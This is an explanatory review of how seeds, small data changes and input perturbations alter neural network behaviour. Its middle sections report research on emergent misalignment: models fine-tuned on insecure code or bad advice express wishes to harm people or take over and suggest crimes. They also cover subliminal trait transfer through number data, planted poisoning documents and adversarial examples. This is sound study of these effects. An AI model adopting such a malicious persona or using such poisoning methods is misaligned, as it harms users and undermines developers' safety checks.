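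Averaging the predictions of several networks makes the results less arbitrary. In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiments, disagreement fell from 10.7% between single networks to 4.1% between groups of five and 2.0% between groups of twenty. Averaging two networks also raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The more repeatable decisions can still be wrong, however, and a group of twenty takes twenty times as much computation to train as a single network.

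Models can also give the same answers with different confidence. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023), Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues trained 100 small networks to tell two classes of picture apart. Some networks had similar accuracy and disagreed with the average of the others by similar amounts, but one of them was unsure about many more pictures. This would matter wherever people review only the cases a model marks as uncertain.

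### Data unlike the training data

Runs differ more when the models are tested on a new kind of data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may rely on different patterns in the data. As long as those patterns lead to the same answer, ordinary tests will not distinguish the models, and an arbitrary choice such as the random seed determines which one the developer gets.

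An underspecified training procedure produces some runs that fail and others that don't, whereas the more familiar problem of misleading data makes every run fail in the same way. If surgeons draw ink marks around suspicious moles, for example, any model trained on the photographs will learn to look for ink and will fail when the ink is missing.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. On ordinary test pictures, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on distorted ones. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of ImageNet pictures and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Part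 of that increase is due to lower accuracy, since the copies got only 26% of ObjectNet right and there were more wrong answers that could differ.

Similar effects appeared in medicine, though the samples were smaller. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions varied in accuracy on particular skin types. Chance could explain the variation for most skin types, but probably not for one of them.

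Jordan's results agree. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, the estimated standard deviation on the underlying distribution was 0.257 points, over seven times the figure for ordinary ImageNet pictures. Such differences are still small, and the largest known differences are in language tasks.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. They scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard benchmark, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time.

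The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose a shortcut. A model can do well on the benchmark by assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever all its words appear there. This rule fails on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies scored anywhere from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Evidently some had learned to use word order to a degree and others had learned only the shortcut, though their benchmark scores were nearly the same.

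Performance varied mostly in one of the special test set's six main categories and was reasonably consistent in the other five. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies that relied on the shortcut and those that did not lie in separate basins, with a loss barrier between them. So in this case, barriers between networks coincided with a difference in what the networks had learned.

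### Language models trained with several seeds

McCoy and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning, whereas *PolyPythias* varied the seed of the whole pre-training run. Apart from the two outlier runs, models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but agreed less on individual answers. The paper measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, probably because all the models were making the same mistakes, and then settled at around 0.5.

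Fehlauer and colleagues found something similar in the probabilities that these models assign to the next token. On rare tokens, the predictions of models with different seeds were further apart at the end of training than at the start, even though each model got steadily better at predicting text. They were closer at the start because untrained models make similar predictions before they have learned anything.

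The overall loss is among the steadiest measures. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of about 0.008 between runs. This figure was about the same whether the researchers changed the starting weights, the order of the data or both. Scores on single benchmarks vary more between runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that eight models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens, varied greatly in accuracy on many standard tests. They still varied substantially when only the starting weights differed. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, were relatively stable.

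Average scores over many tests vary less between runs than scores on a single test, because independent ups and downs partly cancel. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes three runs of a model with 3 billion weights whose average scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but whose scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points. The technique being studied trains a model on artificial sequences before real text, and its measured effect on grammar ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed. Someone who used only one seed could have concluded either that the technique slightly harmed the model's grammar or that it clearly helped.

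The random seed used in fine-tuning a larger model can affect some behaviours much more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-weight model that differ only in the seed. All three models wrote their reasoning entirely in Greek, as intended, and at similar length. But the share of answers that lacked the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. The estimated standard deviation between seeds on the main score was 4.4 points, more than the effect of any change made to the data or the training recipe. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

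There is much less evidence on behaviour that matters for safety. *PolyPythias* includes three tests of gender bias, on which results varied widely between seeds. Its researchers attribute this to the tests, which are small and contain poor questions, and doubt that the models' biases differed so much. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained five copies of the larger BERT and fine-tuned each twenty times. The seeds at both stages affected how much the resulting models relied on gender stereotypes, for example when working out whom a pronoun refers to. None of these studies compared seeds on deception or the refusal of harmful requests, so they can't show whether repeating a training run would produce an equally safe model.

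### Whether separate models learn the same representations

Some researchers think networks become more alike inside as they improve. At every layer, a network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs it treats as similar usually get similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They reported convergence even between models trained on pictures and models trained on text.

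*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this evidence came from how researchers measure similarity. Many common measures give higher scores when the representations are longer lists of numbers, even if the two are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers offer 144 pairs and two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to produce a high best score by chance.

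Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired the items at random, so that a picture no longer went with its own caption, and recorded the best score any two layers reached. They repeated this many times, then counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffled data usually produced. On measures of overall similarity, most of the apparent convergence disappeared.

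Models still converged in their local neighbourhoods. For each item, the measure counts how many of its k nearest neighbours are the same in both models. With ten neighbours and 1,001 items, unrelated models would share 1% on average, regardless of how many numbers each uses to represent an item. Real models shared significantly more, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. The researchers call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

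*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes up which items are close with how close they are. The local measure depends only on the first, while the overall measures depend on both. The paper introduces an overall measure that doesn't compare distances. For each model, it joins all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total length of links, then counts how many links two models share. On this measure, larger models did converge, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. When the distances also had to match, agreement weakened both locally and overall. Models therefore seem to converge on which things are related, and much less on exact distances.

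These studies compare different models, so they provide only indirect evidence about repeated runs of the same model. *PolyPythias* provides more direct evidence. It trained simple classifiers to read information such as parts of speech and sentiment from the models' representations, and the results were similar across seeds.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. Yang and Park trained 278 small language models, differing only in the random seed, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data contained no coordinates, so the models had to infer a map from these statements. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on questions that mixed the two regions.

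The models' pre-training losses all lay within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Low loss was a poor predictor of accuracy, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that did best. The researchers also could not trace success to lucky starting weights or a lucky data order. When they recombined the starting weights and data orders from ten runs, a run's original score did not predict how well its weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other weights.

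The maps inside the models explained much of the difference. In a separate version of the experiment, giving models the cities' true coordinates raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while giving them shuffled coordinates had no effect. Yang and Park also trained two poor models to imitate the internal representation of a good one, which raised their accuracy after fine-tuning to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good model's answers instead left their accuracy at about 7%. So models that give almost the same answers can still differ in what they can learn later.

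Yang and Park also repeated the imitation experiment with the 160-million-weight models from *PolyPythias*, on questions that require two steps of reasoning. Copying a representation from a strong seed into a weak one raised accuracy from 25.6% to 40.3%, but only when they copied it from the deeper layers. This suggests that differences between seeds also matter in more realistic models, though the spread might be smaller there because ordinary text is far more complex than a world of cities and distances.

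## Small changes to training data that alter behaviour widely

Unlike a flipped bit in one weight, a change to the training data can teach a model something that it may then apply in situations very different from the examples it learned from.

### What learning theory expects

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines a measure of how much a model depends on any single training example. The measure compares a model trained on n examples with one trained after removing one of them. A training procedure has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the loss on every possible example by at most β. Bousquet and Elisseeff call a procedure stable if β falls in proportion to 1/n, so that the limit on each example's influence is ten times lower when the data set is ten times as large.

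A stable procedure can't simply memorise its training examples, so its models should do about as well on new data. The lecture notes *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability* give one form of this guarantee. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

loss on new data − loss on training data ≤ β + (βn + M) × √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

With 10,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, a β of 1/10,000 limits the gap to about 0.05. A β of 0.01 gives a limit of about 2.5, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* reports that the limit is useless whenever β is 1/√n or larger, as it is in many common settings, and proves a stronger guarantee.

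Some simple classifiers that penalise large weights achieve a β of order 1/n. Their loss forms a single bowl, and removing one of n examples moves its lowest point only slightly. Deep networks probably don't achieve this. Removing an example changes at least one batch, and Summers and Dinneen's results suggest that even a change that small alters many of the trained network's answers. Uniform stability depends on the worst case, so a single picture whose answer flips is enough to keep β large. More data doesn't obviously help, since networks trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures, also disagreed often.

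Bousquet and Elisseeff also define a weaker property, error stability, which requires only that the average loss on new data hardly changes. Deep networks may well have it, because their average accuracy barely depends on the seed. However, the results for individual people can still flip when the average is stable.

### Removing one person's record

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, studied how far a decision about one person depends on whether somebody else happens to be in the training data. They define the leave-one-out unfairness that a person x experiences as

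max over i and k of | P(x gets answer k from a model trained on all the data) − P(x gets answer k from a model trained without example i) |

The probabilities refer to the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights.

In one experiment, researchers trained small networks on US census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, as a stand-in for creditworthiness. They then retrained the networks with one record removed, keeping the starting weights fixed and the chip's nondeterminism switched off so that nothing else differed. Removing the record of a 39-year-old man who had left school after 11th grade and worked in the service industry changed the prediction for 603 people, about 2% of the data set. One of them was a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a bachelor's degree, who had no obvious connection to him. The original model predicted with a confidence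 of 0.87 that she earned more than $50,000, and the new one predicted that she did not.

Black and Fredrikson removed 100 training records, one at a time. Every removal changed at least one other person's prediction, and about 10% of the people in the census data got a different prediction at least once. The figure was about 7% for a German credit data set. It was 77% for a network that judges whether two photographs show the same face, but that program also created new pairs of photographs during training, which added noise that the researchers could not remove. On most of the data sets, many of the unstable predictions had a confidence above 0.9.

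One remedy is differential privacy, a family of training methods that use randomness to hide whether any one record was in the data. It keeps leave-one-out unfairness to at most e^ε − 1 + δ, where ε and δ measure how much a single record can affect the result. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, removing one record can change the probability of an answer by at most 10.5 percentage points.

### Directed and chaotic effects

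Flipping one bit of one weight might have changed just as many predictions, so we can't conclude that the man's record decided the woman's result.

Suppose that, across many random seeds, 40% of the models trained with the man's record predict that the woman earns more than $50,000, as do 40% of those trained without it. His record then has no effect on her chances, so removing it adds nothing to her leave-one-out unfairness as Black and Fredrikson define it. But if the two results for each seed are independent, the models with and without his record will disagree about her 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, so an experiment with one fixed seed has a 48% chance of giving her the maximum score of 1. Black and Fredrikson's figures therefore show how arbitrary individual predictions are, but not how much of that is due to the records removed.

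The way to find out is to repeat the change with many seeds and average the result:

directed effect = average over seeds of [ behaviour after the change − behaviour without the change ]

For each seed, we can compare a model trained with the change to one trained without it, then average the differences across seeds. If this average is large compared with its margin of error, the change has a directed effect, meaning it tends to shift behaviour the same way each time. In chaotic divergence, the two models can differ a great deal for every seed, but the differences vary in direction and cancel out in the average. Changing a few thousand training examples can instead have a directed effect.

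### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chat models, on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning the model on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on programming data is not enough to cause it.

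*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers found misaligned answers in only about 20% of cases on eight questions chosen after the fact, and in 6% of cases on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI widened the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For every question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers with three random seeds. Wrong answers led to broad misalignment in every subject, while correct ones did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly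 stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical or sports data gave misaligned answers 27% of the time, and those fine-tuned on financial data did so 35% of the time.

The contrast is less clear with text written by people. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

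### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues explain the effect through personas. A language model learns from human text, which includes the words of many kinds of characters. A malicious or careless character would give bad advice, so a model fine-tuned on bad advice can fit the examples by acting more like such a character in all contexts.

To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate features, each with its own direction. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful was active in text from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the activity of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless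 examples also restored normal behaviour, which suggests that the model had changed roles rather than lost what it knew. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and the web pages most closely linked to these features included stories about villains and domination.

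Fine-tuning may also cause misalignment partly by making a model forget its earlier safety training. This can't be the main cause in GPT-4o, because Wang and colleagues saw similar misalignment in a version that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule would let a model learn the bad advice without becoming broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model at the same training loss, and in most of their experiments misalignment grew steadily as the loss fell.

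Schreiber and Goldstein were more successful with insecure code. They saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. On average, that copy had already learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code, so early stopping avoided most of the problem. They had no access to saved copies of GPT-4o, so they reduced its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the skill. Early stopping worked much less well with reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and in all twelve models they tested. Bad medical advice is already close to the harm that the test questions measure, so models are probably less able to learn it without becoming more broadly misaligned.

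Larger models were more susceptible. Among GPT-4o and the twelve open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, the correlation between size and severity of misalignment was 0.67, and only models with more than 200 billion weights became misaligned consistently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after training on insecure code in all four large models it covers. Researchers have also found that a small, nearly constant number of planted documents can affect models of very different sizes. The influence of a few examples therefore doesn't always shrink in proportion to 1/n.

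### Subliminal learning

Emergent misalignment starts from data that a careful reader would recognise as bad, but in the same year Alex Cloud and colleagues described a trait that spreads through data with no visible connection to it. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's more often than it had before fine-tuning. They called this subliminal learning, and misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way.

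The effect was strongest when teacher and student began as the same model. A model with only two weights, u and v, shows why. It has two outputs, u × v and v, and the student is trained to match only the first. Suppose the teacher starts with u = 1 and v = 1, and training raises its v to 1.1, so its first output also rises to 1.1. If the student starts at (1, 1) too, gradient descent matches that output by raising both weights to about 1.05, so the student's second output, v, also rises. If the student starts at (−1, −1), its first output is still 1, but gradient descent brings it to 1.1 by moving both weights to about −1.05, so its second output falls. Both students match the teacher on the output they were trained on, but only the one with the teacher's starting weights picks up the teacher's trait, a higher v.

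The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the small shift in the teacher's weights, and let J be the table of slopes that records how each visible output responds to each weight. The teacher's visible outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η × JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between this step and the teacher's shift is

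Δ · (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever the shift affects the visible outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a similar derivation, which relies on J being the same for both models because they start from the same weights. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the expression is no longer a square.

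*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the argument covers only the first step, because J changes as the weights move. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a whole training run. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no meaning. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to copy only those three outputs, on images of pure noise. It still recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing. At 78% of the steps, the update also pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When the researchers removed that component from each update, the student copied the extra outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of digits.

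### How much the shared weights matter

The most systematic test, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), contradicts the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that subliminal learning strictly requires shared starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo used small language models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pre-training data, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows their results for models with 160 million weights.

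| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. Even the lowest shares are far above chance, so transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, but the effect is usually tiny without them. The strongest transfers between different models often took so much fine-tuning that the student's general command of language suffered. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, those that started from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage.

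Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn in the same proportions, which destroyed any pattern in their order. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in the 160-million-weight models but only 5% to 36% in a family of larger models, so the order of the numbers must matter more there.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student named wolves in up to 50% of its answers, against 9% before training, but only if the test began with the same standard instruction as the fine-tuning examples. Without that instruction, the figure was about 13%. The effect also depended on the number of weights that LoRA could adjust,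 and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. Their title overstates the finding, because Tang and colleagues later produced the effect without LoRA in a smaller model.

### Collapse after a single edit

Model editing changes a stored fact by altering a model's weights directly instead of training it on new examples. In an earlier study, *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a method called ROME to teach GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. After this one edit, the model produced gibberish.

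Testing a model thoroughly after each edit would take too long, so they measured its perplexity on a fixed set of ordinary sentences:

perplexity = exp( −average of ln p )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Yang and colleagues treated anything above 1,000 as a collapse, after checking that higher perplexity went with worse results on other tasks. By this standard, single ROME edits from one standard collection caused 85 collapses in GPT-J, 77 in the older GPT-2-XL and 21 in Llama2-7b. The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to over 184,000. The model had previously supplied the missing last word of a passage 61% of the time, and now it never did.

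A common check missed such failures. It measures whether answers to a sample of unrelated questions stay the same after an edit, but it gave a perfect score to one ruined model and zero to another that still worked normally.

The edits that made GPT-J and GPT-2-XL collapse were largely the same, and most concerned a subject named by a single common word at the start of the sentence. In Llama2-7b, the edits that caused collapse typically concerned a name that ended in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." Yang and colleagues also found that the weights of a collapsed copy of Llama2-7b had changed far more than those of a healthy edited copy. Because a small new fact had produced a large change to the weights, this was a failure of the editing method and provides little evidence about sensitivity to tiny changes.

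Repeated editing was riskier. When the researchers applied the 107 most troublesome edits one after another, the model collapsed within 60 edits for nearly every combination of method and model. GPT-2-XL kept working when edited with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers, but only 23 of the 107 edits took effect. By contrast, 107 ordinary edits with ROME did almost no damage to Llama2-7b.

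### Where the seed still decides

A directed effect has the same direction on average, but its size can vary from run to run. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each of their twelve open models with two random seeds and scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower a model scored after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

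| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Schreiber and Goldstein count only the first two models as consistently misaligned. But all ten differences have the same sign, so for the other three models, the seed seems to have changed the strength of the effect and therefore whether the test could detect it. The remaining seven models showed no significant effect with either seed, and one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, scored about a point higher after training on insecure code.

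The strength of subliminal learning varies even more. Kitkana and Arora repeated their digit experiment with 100 seeds. Every student did much better than guessing, but the worst recognised 26% of digits and the best 76%. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the teacher's numbers mattered much more than the seed used to train the student. This makes sense if the numbers carry the trait, since some random samples will contain more of the signal than others.

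Chance also affects each answer a misaligned model writes. Fine-tuning may raise the share of malicious answers to 20%, but which questions receive one depends partly on the random sampling of tokens. Testing whether a data set is safe to train on therefore requires fine-tuning with several seeds and sampling many answers per question. A developer who fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code only once, with the first seed, would have found no significant problem.

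## Small changes to the input of a finished model

A small change to the input of a finished model can flip the model's answer in a single pass, because the model adds up the effects of thousands of input numbers at once. The change doesn't grow over training steps, since a finished model no longer learns.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

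score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose that each input may change by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, we add ε to every input with a positive weight and subtract ε from every input with a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it rises by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each input stays the same however many inputs there are, but the total effect grows in proportion to n. If we instead add or subtract ε at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of n. The table shows both for ε = 0.007 and weights of size 0.01.

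| Number of inputs | Largest possible change in score | Typical change with random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| 150,528 | 10.5 | 0.027 |

The last row corresponds to a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel. If the model turns its score into a probability with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), a rise of 10.5 in the score can raise the probability from 0.7% to 99.6%. A change of 0.007 is realistic. It corresponds to the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit picture can record, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change how GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, classified a picture.

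They also tested a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits, but 99% after the worst possible change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink). People can still read the changed digits easily. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit of a starting weight, linear models gave identical answers, so a model can be stable in training but very sensitive to its input.

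### The Lipschitz constant and the decision boundary

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the steepest response the function can have anywhere. Its value depends on how we measure distance. If the distance is the largest change to any single input, the Lipschitz constant of a linear score is the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 1,505 for the picture in the table. A network passes its input through several layers, and its constant can be as large as the product of the layers' constants. Three layers that each stretch differences by at most ten can together stretch them by up to a thousand.

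Even when the score is steep, the answer changes only when the input crosses a decision boundary, the set of inputs for which two classes have equal scores. A very small step across the boundary can change the answer from "3" to "7". In the example, a score of −5 is 5 away from the boundary at zero, so no change smaller than 5/1,505, or about 0.0033 per input, can flip the answer. If the score were −0.01, a much smaller change could flip it.

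### Changes found by searching and changes made at random

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already shown this vulnerability in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used an optimisation program to find the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Changes that people could hardly see made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a variety of pictures as ostriches.

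Random changes had much less effect. One of the small digit-recognition networks misclassified every picture when the changes were found by search and averaged 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of 0.1, almost twice as large, caused no errors.

Changes found by searching for ways to fool one network sometimes fooled others too. Two of the digit networks, with hidden layers of different widths, made no errors on the original training pictures. The wider network misclassified 6.6% of the pictures altered to fool the narrower one, and the narrower network misclassified 20.3% of those altered to fool the wider one. These changes therefore depend on something that separately trained networks partly share, unlike a rounding error in training, whose effect has no consistent direction.

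Random changes are so much weaker because a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the shortest route to the boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary near a picture is fairly flat, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest effective change, where d is the number of inputs. For ImageNet pictures, this factor is about 400. Searching for a change within a random 1% of the dimensions reduces the factor to ten. For such partial searches, the measured sizes were on average within about 10% of the prediction in all four networks tested.

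The linear argument does not fully explain deep networks. Many of them are made of linear pieces joined together, and for the argument to apply directly, a picture and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that networks are less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. The result of Fawzi and colleagues still holds because it requires only that the boundary be fairly flat, and the score can change nonlinearly between the picture and the boundary. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) likewise describes boundaries that are simple near typical pictures and far from those pictures in most random directions.

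The main defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, but it works only partly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks defended this way. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 75.28% when an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. The best undefended networks reach 99.5% on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, the defended networks averaged 73% on ordinary pictures and 47% under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives similar figures for some of the stronger ImageNet networks, such as 75.0% on ordinary pictures and 53.6% under attack.

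### Spaces, separators and greetings

The smallest possible edit to a prompt adds, removes or replaces one character. This can change one or more tokens, each of which the model represents as a long list of numbers. An extra space that a reader would overlook may therefore change those numbers substantially.

Early studies found large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of prompts but not their instructions or worked examples. For example, they wrote "PASSAGE" instead of "Passage" or replaced a colon with a dash. On 53 classification tasks, they measured the spread, which is the accuracy with the best format minus that with the worst. With ten random formats per task, the median spread across several open models was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B,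 which has 13 billion weights. For GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, they searched 320 formats and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

A spread compares only the best and worst formats, so it tends to grow as more formats are tried and overstates the effect of a typical change. Even so, comparisons between models are unreliable, because a format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format.

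Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, counted changed answers as well as measuring accuracy. They tested GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 on 11,000 questions from 11 tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or judging grammar, with 24 variations of the prompt. The models always selected the most probable token. Adding one space at the beginning or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of GPT-3.5's answers, about 5%, but its accuracy only fell from 78.6% to 78.5% with the space at the beginning and 78.4% with it at the end. Ending the prompt with "Thank you" lowered accuracy to 78.0%. Larger models were generally less sensitive to the variations.

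As with different training seeds, gains and losses on individual questions nearly cancelled out. The space may not have caused all 500 changes, though. The variations Salinas and Morstatter list do not include repeating the prompt unchanged, and a hosted model can give different answers to identical prompts even when it always selects the most probable token.

Salinas and Morstatter tested whether GPT-3.5's answers are less stable on questions that people find ambiguous. They used online comments, each labelled as toxic or not by at least 100 people. For small changes to the prompt, the correlation between human disagreement and instability in the model's answers was only 0.12. The comments people disagree about are evidently mostly not the ones near the model's decision boundary, where a small change can switch the answer.

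### How much of the effect came from scoring

The scoring method can make a model seem more sensitive to format than it is. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by checking which of the permitted answers it gave the highest probability. The spreads were even larger when they checked whether its reply began with exactly the expected words. Both methods can mark a model wrong when it would give the right answer in another form. If a new format makes the model write "The answer is Paris" instead of "B", its score falls even though its answer is the same.

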